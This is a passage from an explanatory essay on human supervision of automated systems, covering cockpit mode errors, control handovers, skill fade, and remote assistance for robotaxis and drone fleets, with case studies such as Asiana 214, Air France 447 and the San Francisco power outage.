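When each rock had to go in a 10-centimetre square, people succeeded more often with the joystick (94%) than with supervision (88%). With the joystick, they could make small corrections until they let go of the rock, while under supervision the robot went to the spot they had looked at. The average times imply about 52 seconds per precise placement by joystick and 19 under supervision, or about 55 and 22 seconds per correctly placed rock after allowing for misses. Supervision would therefore still be much quicker if people could safely try again, but this advantage would not apply if a miss would break the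 sample.

In a simulator study by He and colleagues, participants spent 8% of their viewing time on the robot's gripper when they supervised the robot, compared with 32% when they steered it. This is efficient while the gripper works, but it might make them slower to notice a bad grip. The study did not test what happened when the automation failed, and the simulator gave the robot the exact position of every rock.

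In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied supervision without any control task. Eighteen participants monitored a simulated driverless car or drone while up to three other vehicles closed in on it. The participants used screens, a vest that vibrated to show where each hazard was coming from, or both. Afterwards they reported the hazards and rated their awareness and workload.

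| Display | Awareness, car | Awareness, drone | Workload, car | Workload, drone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screens only | 21.28 | 15.98 | 4.74 | 5.44 |
| Vest only | 23.69 | 21.52 | 4.64 | 5.53 |
| Both | 25.45 | 21.52 | 4.81 | 5.79 |

Drones were harder to monitor because hazards could also come from above or below. The vest raised people's ratings of their awareness without significantly changing their workload, even with the screens switched off.

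That last result shows the weakness of self-ratings. Someone who can't see anything surely knows less about the surroundings than someone watching four camera views. The vest signalled almost exactly what participants would have to report, which probably made them more confident. It also never gave a false signal. If it had missed a hazard, participants might have missed it too, as people did when the highlighting failed in the air traffic control experiment. Nobody had to take control, so the study can't show whether the vest would help people respond.

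### Skills that fade without practice

Wickens attributes poor recovery partly to the loss of manual skill, which experiments lasting a few hours can't test. In a classic study published in 1958, Robert Ammons and colleagues taught people either a sequence of control movements or a continuous tracking task similar to flying, then tested them after breaks of up to two years. People lost more skill after longer breaks, but regained it with much less practice than they had needed to learn it. Such quick relearning is more useful to an operator who can practice before taking over than to a driver who has ten seconds to do so.

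Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator in 2014. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognizing a failed instrument.

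The pilots retained their manual skills better than their thinking skills, although Bainbridge had worried that operators would lose their timing and judgment of force. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may retain the thinking skills if they stay mentally engaged while supervising. Pilots who fly by hand with the map display on may therefore miss the practice they need most.

A single test of sixteen pilots can't show how much skill each had lost, because nobody had measured their skill before they spent years flying with automation. They had also learned to fly by hand first, which may not be true of future operators. To measure the loss directly, researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly over several years and compare them with others who continued to work manually. The experiments behind the lumberjack effect were too short for this, and none of the experiments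 Johnson reviewed did it.

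## Why people lose track of the control mode, and how control is transferred

Pilots who can fly well by hand may still do the wrong thing if the aircraft isn't in the mode they think it is. A mode is a state in which a machine pursues certain goals and responds to commands in a certain way. A phone has a few modes, such as airplane mode. A machine that shares work with a person can have many, because each function may be under different control.

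Suppose an aircraft has four functions, each controlled by the pilot, the computer or both. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. Each could change into any of the other 80, so there are 81 × 80 = 6,480 possible changes. If only one function could change at a time, each combination could change in 4 × 2 = 8 ways, which still makes 81 × 8 = 648 possible changes.

Nobody has to memorize every combination, because designers rule out many of them and most of the rest behave alike. The exceptions cause trouble because a pilot who has learned the usual behaviour has no reason to expect anything else. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) lists several design flaws that lead to confusion, including automation that behaves the same way in all but one or a few of its modes.

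### Mode errors and unrequested changes

A mode error occurs when a person takes an action that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, treats it as a joint breakdown of person and machine. The person must lose track of the mode, and the machine must respond to the same input differently in different modes.

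Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied these errors in airline cockpits. In one aircraft, pilots used a single display to enter either a rate of descent or an angle of descent, depending on the mode. An entry of 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as one of 2.5 degrees. At 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent loses about 620 feet per minute, so a pilot who meant to enter an angle but was in the rate mode could descend about four times as fast as intended.

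Older devices changed mode only when someone told them to. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, Sarter and Woods were more concerned with automation that also changes mode without a direct command, for instance when it reaches a target altitude or has to keep the aircraft within safe limits. The pilot can then make an error by failing to intervene when the aircraft starts doing something that requires it.

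A crash at Bangalore in 1990 involved a change of this kind. The aircraft had a mode called "open descent", in which the engines idled and the automation ignored any altitude limits programmed for the approach. One of the three ways to enter it worked only within 200 feet of the target altitude, where choosing a lower altitude changed the mode as well as the target. Sarter and Woods think the pilot entered the mode this way without realizing it. The crew noticed the mode 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover because the engines were at idle.

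To see how common such gaps were, Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated trip that included many awkward events. When they had to abort a takeoff, 13 of the 20 did not realize that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines, so they did not disconnect it. Only four made no mistakes with the automation, and one of those said he had just been following the procedure. Fourteen pilots suggested at least one way of leaving the automatic approach mode that would not have worked. When the radio signal that guides the descent failed, some took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display. The only sign was that some symbols had disappeared.

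Most of the pilots were experienced with these cockpits and could handle routine flying. The gaps showed in urgent situations that seldom arise on ordinary flights, so the pilots had had little chance to discover them.

### The speed that nobody was controlling

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 flown by Asiana Airlines was too high on its approach to San Francisco. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change". But the target altitude was set above the aircraft's current altitude, so the aircraft began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

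Pulling back the levers stopped the climb, but it also put the autothrottle, which adjusts engine thrust, into a mode called HOLD. In this mode, the autothrottle does not control speed. HindSight (2014), an aviation safety magazine, says that HOLD appeared in green on a display in front of each pilot. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed it.

At 500 feet the aircraft was flying at 137 knots, the correct approach speed, but it was slowing rapidly. It was also descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of 700. The crew noticed the low speed at about 200 feet and tried to abort the landing below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away. It hit a seawall, and three of the 291 passengers died.

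The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) describes another hidden dependency. Each pilot had a flight director, a display that shows where to steer, with its own switch. If both switches had been off, the autothrottle would have changed mode again and held 137 knots. The instructor, who was monitoring the approach, loosely followed an informal airline practice of turning both switches off and then one back on, but the two were never off at the same time.

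According to KQED, Asiana accepted that the crew had failed to monitor the speed, but argued that the autothrottle should have maintained it. US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem. The probable causes listed by the NTSB included the crew's handling of the descent and poor monitoring. The contributing factors it listed included the complexity of the automation and inadequate descriptions of it in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training.

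That division of blame seems fair. Pilots have to watch their airspeed in any mode, and these pilots could have read it on their instruments throughout. But pulling the levers to idle is normal when an aircraft is too high, and a design in which this also removes automatic speed control is likely to mislead a pilot eventually. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration for a special review of how the 777 controls airspeed, and for work on alerts that warn of low speed in time to recover close to the ground.

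Two automatic functions can also work against each other. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, describe a fatal Turkish Airlines accident in which the autothrottle wrongly entered the mode for the last moments before touchdown and reduced power. The autopilot, a separate system, kept flying the approach.

### Corrections that hide a fault

An autopilot that compensates for a fault can keep the crew from noticing how serious the fault is. In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost power. The autopilot countered the resulting pull to the right, correcting more as the imbalance grew, until it could correct no further. The aircraft rolled over and fell 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. Everyone on board survived.

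Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, uses this case in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) to argue that poor feedback was to blame, not too much automation. He imagines that the captain had handed the aircraft to the first officer instead of to an autopilot. The captain would have been just as far out of the loop, but the first officer would probably have remarked that the aircraft needed more and more correction, and the two would have looked for the reason.

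In another of Norman's cases, a crew did find the reason in time. An airliner was losing fuel from one wing, and its autopilot was correcting for the uneven weight without alerting the crew. The flight engineer mentioned an odd reading on a fuel gauge. The captain then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right and had the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft began to roll. By then, one side was about 2,000 pounds heavier than the other.

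Norman argues that automation isn't the essential problem, and cites a 1979 crash on Cape Cod in which the first officer was watching a human captain. The captain seldom answered warnings, so when he didn't answer them on this flight, the first officer failed to realize that the captain was incapacitated. United Airlines had tested the same situation in a simulator, with captains pretending to be subtly incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the ground, and the other pilots took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognize and correct the problem.

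Norman concluded that automation had reached an awkward, intermediate level of intelligence. It could take over a person's work but could not handle every abnormality or comment on its own difficulties as a colleague would. He wanted designers to make it either more or less intelligent.

Norman's account of the China Airlines flight slightly oversimplifies what happened. He says the crew were unaware of the developing problem. But according to the official probable cause, which the Aviation Safety Network reproduces, the captain was preoccupied with a malfunction, did not monitor his flight instruments properly, and relied too much on the autopilot after the engine lost thrust. So he knew about the engine trouble but missed its effect on the aircraft, which fits Norman's argument about feedback almost as well.

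A more serious difficulty is that the information was available in most of these cases. The autopilots turned the control wheels in front of the pilots, and Asiana's displays showed HOLD. Norman recognized this and wanted feedback that draws attention to a change without adding another alarm, but he admitted that nobody yet knew how to design it.

A warning based on how much correction the autopilot is applying would be a first step. Suppose an autopilot can turn the wheel by up to 20 degrees, and a growing fault requires one more degree every minute. An alert at 10 degrees would give the crew 10 minutes to investigate before the autopilot reaches its limit, while an alert at the limit would give them no time.

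### Four minutes on Air France 447

The crew of Air France Flight 447 received plenty of signals but could not reconcile them, so more feedback would not necessarily have saved the flight. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had left two copilots in charge while he rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the airspeed readings became inconsistent.

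The Flight Safety Foundation explains that the flight control system then worked as designed. It rejected the data, disconnected the autopilot and autothrottle, and changed to a control law with fewer protections. A control law is the set of rules the computers use to turn a pilot's stick movements into movements of the aircraft. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. In the A330's normal law, the computers prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick right back, but in the alternate law that replaced it, the same pull could stall the aircraft.

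| Time (UTC) | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnected, then the autothrottle. The pilot flying said "I have the controls" and raised the nose. |
| 02:10:16 | The other copilot said "we've lost the speeds" and mentioned alternate law. |
| About 02:10:36 | The speed on the left-hand display became correct again, after 29 seconds. The aircraft was still climbing. |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept raising the nose. |
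| About 02:11:42 | The captain returned. The measured speeds became invalid and the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was deep in a stall. |
| About 02:12:17 | The pilot flying lowered the nose. The speeds became valid again and the stall warning returned. |
| 02:14:28 | The aircraft hit the sea. |

To recover from a stall, a pilot has to lower the nose. On this flight, the stall warning stopped as the stall got worse, then sounded again when the pilot finally lowered the nose. Investigators of the crash, which killed everyone on board, found that the crew never identified the stall or connected the loss of airspeed with the procedure for it.

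The pilot flying announced almost at once that he had control, and the other copilot named the new control law. The crew had more than four minutes, far longer than any driver gets, but they did not understand the aircraft's state. Before the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft had been cruising steadily with its nose about 2.5 degrees up, and keeping roughly that attitude and thrust would probably have carried it safely through the 29 seconds. To see this, the pilots had to recognize that an instrument had failed, which Casner's airline pilots also found hard in the simulator.

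It also became unclear which copilot was flying. At 02:11:37, the copilot who had been monitoring took over by switching priority to his own stick. The other took it back almost at once, and neither announced the change. Later, both moved their sticks at the same time, according to the recorders. The automation on Flight 447 had disconnected, whereas the 737 MAX crews later had to counteract automation that kept activating.

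### Matching the controller to the hand

A change of control can also disturb the machine physically. Suppose a driver is holding the throttle 40% open and switches on cruise control. A common type of controller calculates the throttle opening as

output = *K*p × *e* + *I*

where *e* is the error, the difference between the target speed and the actual speed. *K*p determines how strongly the controller reacts to the present error. The integral term *I* is a weighted running total of past errors. On a long hill it grows until the throttle is open far enough to hold the target speed.

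If the car is 3 km/h below its target speed and *K*p is 2, the present error contributes 2 × 3 = 6 points. For the output to match the driver's 40, *I* has to start at 34. But if the controller has kept an *I* of 50 from the last hill, the output will be 56, and the throttle will jump by 16 points. To prevent this, engineers make the controller keep resetting *I* for as long as the driver is in control:

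*I* = manual output − *K*p × *e*

They call the result bumpless transfer. Without the resetting, a controller that keeps adding up errors while disconnected can drift far. If each km/h of error adds 0.2 points per second, an error of 3 km/h adds 36 points in a minute.

Handing control back to the person raises the same problem in reverse. If the automation is holding the throttle at 40% and the person's lever is at 25%, the throttle will drop by 15 percentage points when the automation disconnects. To prevent this jump, a designer can have the automation move the lever along with the throttle, block the transfer until the two settings match, or change gradually from one setting to the other.

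When a more complicated system changes mode, it has to carry over much more than one number. *Analogue-digital systems with modes of physical behaviour* (2014) proposes separating the component that decides to change mode from the component that translates the old mode's information into a form the new mode can use. Some states may have no valid translation, so the system needs another response for them, such as an emergency shutdown.

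A smooth transfer can still be a bad one. If the cruise control still has a motorway target of 130 km/h when the driver switches it on in a town at 50 km/h, resetting *I* will keep the throttle at 40% for the first instant. The error of 80 km/h will then raise *I* by 16 points per second, and the car will speed up. A smooth transfer also removes a jolt that might have alerted the driver to the change, so the display has to make the change obvious.

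### Drivers with outdated steering habits

People also keep acting on old settings after the situation changes. In 2016, Russell, Harbott and colleagues tested this in *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, using an experimental car with an adjustable steering ratio. The ratio determines how far the front wheels turn for a given turn of the steering wheel. At 15 to 1, for example, turning the steering wheel 30 degrees turns the front wheels 2 degrees, while at 10 to 1 it turns them 3 degrees.

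Space Daily's *Taking back control of an autonomous car affects human steering behavior* (2016) describes a test-track study in which 22 drivers resumed control and changed lanes, sometimes after the steering ratio had changed. When the steering had become more sensitive, they overshot the first big movement and made many more corrections, according to Popular Science's *New study*. They adapted with practice. The car then drove them back to the start, and when they tried again with the original ratio, they turned the wheel too little.

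ISRAEL21c's *Steering an autonomous car may put you on road to disaster* reports that the drivers knew about the changes in advance, but that this knowledge did not correct their steering. The researchers distinguish explicit learning, which a person can put into words, from the implicit learning that guides the hands. A message on a screen can correct a driver's explicit knowledge at once, but the driver needs some practice to adjust how they steer.

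Ordinary cars seldom change their steering ratio so abruptly during a trip, but a change of speed can have a similar effect. In the simplest model of a car, the sideways force from a given turn of the wheel grows with the square of the speed, so a driver who hands over control at 50 km/h and takes it back at 120 km/h would get almost six times the force from the same turn. Russell and colleagues tested only one kind of change on one car, so their results can't show how long drivers would need to adjust on a motorway. They do suggest that a car should avoid requiring a sharp manoeuvre just after a takeover, or should keep helping with the steering during that time.

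### Picking up a task again

How easily someone resumes a task also depends on what they could see while the computer was doing it. Ballas, Heitmeyer and Pérez (1992), in *Evaluating Two Aspects of Direct Manipulation in Advanced Cockpits*, gave 20 people two tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a gunsight on an enemy aircraft, and in another window they labelled approaching targets as hostile or neutral. The computer took over the labelling whenever the joystick task became hard, and handed it back when the joystick task became easier.

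Five people used each of four interfaces. The targets appeared either as moving symbols on a map or as rows in a table, and people responded by touching the screen or typing on a keypad. Ballas and colleagues measured the *automation deficit* by comparing how quickly people made their first and seventh decisions after resuming the task.

People who used the map and touchscreen had almost no deficit. Those who used the map and keypad, or the table and touchscreen, were clearly slower on their first decision than on their seventh. Those who used the table and keypad were slow on both, so a small deficit alone doesn't prove that an interface is good.

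The four interfaces differed just after the handover, but not significantly in speed or accuracy over the whole session, so a test of average performance alone would have missed the difference. People with the map also felt more aware of the situation when they resumed, and some had noticed that activity picked up shortly before the computer returned the task. People with the table had the same information but did not see the pattern.

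The map and touchscreen were worse in some ways. When people only had to confirm a target's colour, those with a map had a larger deficit than those with a table. People who used the touchscreen were worse at the joystick task for the first few seconds after resuming the labelling, probably because both tasks required pointing. The experiment had five people per interface, only two licensed pilots in total and an invented task, so it is better evidence that the interface matters than that maps and touchscreens are always best.

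### What a handover must settle

These cases suggest five things that a person and a machine, or two people, have to settle when control changes hands.

| What to settle | What can happen otherwise |
| --- | --- |
| Who has control | Both copilots of Flight 447 moved their sticks at once. |
| Of what | Asiana's pilot took over the flight path and thought the autothrottle still had the speed. |
| From when | In United's simulator, for up to 4 minutes nobody was properly flying the aircraft. |
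| In what state | The China Airlines autopilot was holding a large correction that the captain had not noticed. |
| How it is confirmed | The word HOLD appeared on Asiana's displays, but nobody read it out. |

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) also recommends that displays always show the current mode, the automation's goal in that mode, and what would make it switch to another. Displays often omit the last item. The HOLD indication would have been more useful to Asiana's crew if it had also shown that nothing was protecting their speed.

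Sarter and Woods suggest signalling mode changes by sound or touch, because pilots' eyes are already busy. They also suggest showing a history of what the automation has done. They considered requiring every crew member to agree to each input, but thought this could create more work than the automation saved. Their most direct suggestion is to have fewer and simpler modes, but manufacturers find that hard because different customers want different functions.

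### A robot with only two modes

*Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025) describes a bolt-tightening robot that illustrates how a system can use fewer modes, and the drawbacks of doing so. The robot is designed for places such as nuclear facilities, where people should stay at a distance. The job has six steps, from approaching the bolt to withdrawing, and the operator has to approve the result of each before the robot begins the next.

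Within a step, authority is "binary and exclusive". Either the robot works while the operator supervises, or the operator takes full remote control with a stylus that pushes back when the robot touches something. Six steps with two modes each give 12 combinations of step and mode, and the operator always knows who is moving the arm.

The transfer follows several of the principles above. The system goes to a safe state before control is transferred. The operator then turns the stylus to match the tool's orientation before connecting the two. The low-level controller ignores any commanded position too far from the arm's actual position, so a stale command can't make the arm lunge.

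In 20 trials, an experienced operator took over in 3 to 10 seconds to tighten the bolt by hand, and succeeded in 19. In the other trial, the robot collided with itself, although the operator could have seen the danger on the display, which showed the robot's full posture. So the operator knew which mode the robot was in but was not aware of everything that mattered in that mode. With one operator and 20 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 75% to nearly 100%.

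The drawback of this clarity is that an operator who sees the tool going in slightly crooked can't nudge it straight while the robot carries on, and has to stop the robot, take over completely and do the step by hand. This would be too restrictive for some other work. Pagliara and colleagues mention polishing, in which people need to make small corrections as the robot moves. By contrast, *FleetScape* (2026), which is about supervising groups of drones, calls for fluid movement between levels of control without losing sight of the whole mission.

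A delay of a few seconds hardly matters when a robot is working on a bolt, since the robot can stop safely and the work can wait. Pagliara and colleagues cite a study of similar work at a fusion laboratory, where remote operators needed between 163 and 240 seconds per bolt, so a 10-second handover adds little. On a motorway the same delay could be far too long, and the robot's rule would also forbid Abbink's shared steering.

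## Whether a remote person can supervise many machines and take one over

Like the operator of the bolt-tightening robot, the person who helps a robotaxi works at a distance, but may also have other cars to help. Companies use such people in two ways. In *remote assistance*, a form of supervisory control, the person gives the vehicle advice or authorization, and the vehicle keeps control of its own movement. In *remote driving*, which is direct control over a radio link, the person steers, accelerates and brakes.

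### What the companies told a senator

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Of their replies, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gave the clearest account of remote assistance. Aurora's driverless trucks send requests for help with problems such as an unusual road closure. Staff in Texas and Pennsylvania make a suggestion, and the truck acts on it only if it can find a safe way to do so. Nobody can steer or brake the truck remotely. If nobody answers, the truck handles the situation itself, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

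Waymo does much the same on a larger scale. According to its letter, about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for more than 3,000 cars. About half of its agents work in the Philippines and the rest in the United States, including a specialist team that handles collisions and talks to the police. No agent watches a particular car. When a car requests help, the system passes the request to a qualified agent who is free, who usually answers within seconds. The car remains in control while it waits. Requests range from checking whether the cabin is clean to working out how to get around an obstacle.

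Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that comes close to it. If a car has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February, nobody had used the tool outside training.

Tesla staff in Austin and Palo Alto can take direct control of a robotaxi as a last resort. In its letter, Tesla says they can do this only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. This lets Tesla move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

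The car's software must grant access first, and it limits acceleration as well as speed. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of remotely operated ground robots, describes a similar arrangement called safeguarded teleoperation, in which a person drives but the robot checks each command and can refuse a dangerous one.

By their own accounts, none of the seven companies relies on a remote person to prevent a crash. Where a remote person can move the car, it must first be stationary or nearly so. This makes the job very different from that of a Level 3 driver, who may have to take over at motorway speed.

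### Advice that the car can't check

The companies also told Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore unsafe advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), his office's analysis of the replies, casts doubt on this with a case that the National Transportation Safety Board investigated. After a remote agent gave it incorrect information, a Waymo illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

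One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows a weakness in the safeguard. A car can avoid hitting a cyclist it has detected, whatever the agent suggests. It is less able to catch a wrong answer about something it can't interpret, which is often the reason it requested help.

Markey's office wonders whether a slow connection gave the agent an outdated picture, or whether the agent lacked a US driving licence, since Waymo requires its agents in the Philippines to hold only a local one. Either is possible, but an agent who joins a scene for only a few seconds can also misread it, wherever they are. Feng and colleagues note that remote operators have to judge a place from incomplete and delayed information, and that experienced operators do this better.

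### What they would not disclose

None of the seven companies disclosed how often its staff intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and withheld its operating manuals and its rules on how many vehicles each agent may support. Tesla didn't answer that question or those about delay and crashes in which remote staff had played a part. Motional said the share of its remote interactions involving unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% in 2022 to about 6%. This doesn't show that its cars need less help, because the total number of interactions could have risen.

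Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* reports that Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, thinks companies withhold their figures on remote help because they would show "how not-capable these systems really are". Waymo replies that a count of requests would be misleading because its cars often ask for help when they could confidently proceed, and they resolve the vast majority of questions before an agent answers.

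Waymo's published totals set an upper limit on how much remote help its cars get. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo gives about 400,000 rides a week, so even if every agent were always busy, rides would get an average of only 106 seconds of help each. That is too little for people to be secretly driving the cars, but it is enough for ten questions of ten seconds each, so Cummings could still be right that the cars need help often. Waymo could settle the matter by publishing how many of the agents' answers changed what a car did.

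### What a third of a second does

A remote driver acts on an old picture. The video takes time to arrive and the command takes time to return, so before a correction can take effect the car travels

distance = speed × (delay to the person + delay back to the car)

During a total delay of 0.3 seconds, a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 4.2 metres at 50 km/h. If the remote driver also takes one second to react, the car travels just under 6 metres at 10 mph and 18 metres at 50 km/h before it begins to respond.

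The table applies the formula to the typical delays that companies gave Markey. Motional reported the delay for both directions. The other companies reported it for one direction, so the table doubles their figures.

| Company | Total delay | Distance at 10 mph | Distance at 50 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May Mobility | 0.20–0.28 s | 0.9–1.3 m | 2.8–3.9 m |
| Waymo, US staff | 0.30 s | 1.3 m | 4.2 m |
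| Motional | 0.38 s | 1.7 m | 5.3 m |
| Nuro | 0.40 s | 1.8 m | 5.6 m |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 0.50 s | 2.2 m | 6.9 m |

These are typical values, and connections are sometimes much slower. May Mobility's worst case was half a second one way. None of the companies in the table lets staff drive its cars remotely. Tesla does, but it gave no figure.

Delay also makes people less accurate. In a 1993 experiment, Scott MacKenzie and Colin Ware asked people to hit targets on a screen with a mouse. When the cursor lagged by 225 milliseconds, people took 64% longer than with almost no lag and made more than three times as many errors. The extra time grew with the difficulty of the target, which suggests that delay matters most when a remote driver has to squeeze through a narrow gap. Markey's office cites a 2019 study by Stefan Neumeier and others as evidence that a delay of 300 milliseconds can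 be dangerous in driving.

His office then worries about similar delays in remote assistance, although it concedes that no research has established what delay would make assistance dangerous. This worry seems overdone, because using staff in the Philippines adds about 0.2 seconds to an exchange that takes several seconds anyway, and the car keeps monitoring the road. Like the robot arm that Ferrell and Sheridan proposed for the Moon, the car runs its fast control loop locally. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes similar designs for humanoid robots, in which a distant person guides the robot's movements while its own computer keeps it from falling over.

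### German and British rules

German law treats remote supervision and remote driving separately. Since 2021 it has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas if a "technical supervisor" can remotely switch the vehicle off or approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor doesn't drive, and the vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Remote driving has its own regulation, which took effect on 1 December 2025 as a five-year trial. It also requires an approved area and treats the person at the remote controls as the driver.

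Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for journeys with nobody in charge on board, but requires a licensed operator to oversee them. The Law Commission of England and Wales found in 2023 that no law expressly prohibited remote driving. It recommended requiring companies to get permission for remote driving when the driver can't see the vehicle directly. It also recommended banning people abroad from driving vehicles in Britain, because the authorities could hardly enforce the law against them. Such a ban would stop a person in Manila from steering a car in London, but would not cover the kind of advice that Waymo's agents give.

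### How many machines one person can look after

A remote driver can drive only one car at a time, so remote driving saves labour only if cars seldom need it. An adviser can serve many. Robotics researchers estimate how many with a figure called *fan-out*:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The number of machines one person can supervise is the neglect time divided by the interaction time, plus one. Neglect time is how long a machine can work before it needs attention, and interaction time is how long the person then spends on it. The added one is the machine the person is currently helping. If a car runs for 60 minutes between requests and each request takes one minute, one person can look after 61 cars.

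That supervisor would never have a free minute, and the cars would have to need help one after another, with no overlap. If 30 cars need help at random times, the supervisor is busy about half the time and a car waits about half a minute on average. If something makes all 30 need help at once, the average wait is 14.5 minutes and the last car waits 29. The company would then need five supervisors instead of one to keep the longest wait to five minutes.

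In 2008, Cummings and P. J. Mitchell added waiting time to a fan-out model, which predicts how many drones one operator can control. The waiting time included delays when an operator failed to notice that a drone needed help. The predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67%, and most of the waiting came from lost situation awareness. Even when the drones were highly automated and needed help only with exceptions, the number fell by 36%.

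Waymo has 3,000 cars and 70 agents, or about 43 cars per agent. Agents may well be able to handle that many on an ordinary day, but on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars in San Francisco needed help at the same time.

### San Francisco without traffic lights

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of the city that day. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that they may cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. A Waymo director said the cars managed fairly well at first, the Voice of San Francisco reports. The trouble grew as the power cut lasted into the evening.

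Waymo told the state regulator that 829 of its cars had operated in the area affected by the power cut between noon and 11 pm. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes each, which is almost two per car and at least 53 hours in total. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

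Emergency staff could not easily get help either. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

Waits like these require more than a single burst of requests. Suppose Waymo had 70 agents on duty, as it did two months later, and each request took a minute. If all 829 cars had sent a request at the same moment, the last would have waited about 11 minutes. But a car that gets across one dark junction soon reaches another and may send a new request, and the same agents also serve other cities. If 75 requests arrive each minute and the agents can answer 70, the queue grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one takes more than four minutes to reach an agent.

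Stopped cars also create more work. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have had to free them in a particular order. Coordinating this is hard if the system treats each request separately and sends it to whichever agent is free. That arrangement is efficient on a quiet day, but it leaves nobody responsible for monitoring the whole junction.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the fault appeared to lie in "operational management" and not in the cars' software. The two are hard to separate here because Waymo's managers decided how many agents to have and how many cars to leave on the road, but the cars requested help because their software was cautious at dark junctions. Engineers could have foreseen that a power cut would trigger that caution in hundreds of cars at once.

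Waymo has since said it will send its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross more decisively. This should lengthen the neglect time, but it removes a human check in unusual conditions. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors its remote staff's workload and can take cars out of service if necessary. That protects against unforeseen causes of overload, as long as the cars can get off the road without help.

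Cummings argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage shows that remote assistance needs regulation. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) has announced a bill on the location and qualifications of remote staff, signal delay and reporting. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews. Of the subjects in Markey's bill, only reporting is very relevant to the problem in San Francisco, where cars waited minutes for a free agent. A rule on how quickly a company must respond when a whole district loses power would address that delay more directly.

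### Five, ten and fifteen drones

Drone pilots have a harder job because they may have to supervise a fleet and also fly one of the drones by hand. *FleetScape* tests this with a mixed-reality headset that shows a miniature city on a virtual table. A pilot can watch the whole fleet, redirect one drone by placing new waypoints, or zoom in on it and fly it with two joysticks. The pilot can fly only one drone manually at a time. The others continue by themselves and hold their position if they have a serious problem, such as losing their GPS signal.

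In early versions, when a pilot switched from the fleet to a single drone, the map automatically centred on that drone, turned and followed it. This was quick, but pilots said they lost track of the rest of the mission, so the final version zooms in more gently.

Six experienced pilots each inspected simulated buildings in seven-minute sessions with 5, 10 and 15 drones. The simulation paused three times per session so the pilots could answer questions about the mission and the drones. In the results below, awareness is scored from 0 to 1 and workload from 1 to 10.

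| Drones | Awareness of the mission | Awareness of the drones | Workload | Inspection points per drone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 4.2 | 39.6 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 5.8 | 38.2 |
| 15 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 6.3 | 32.1 |

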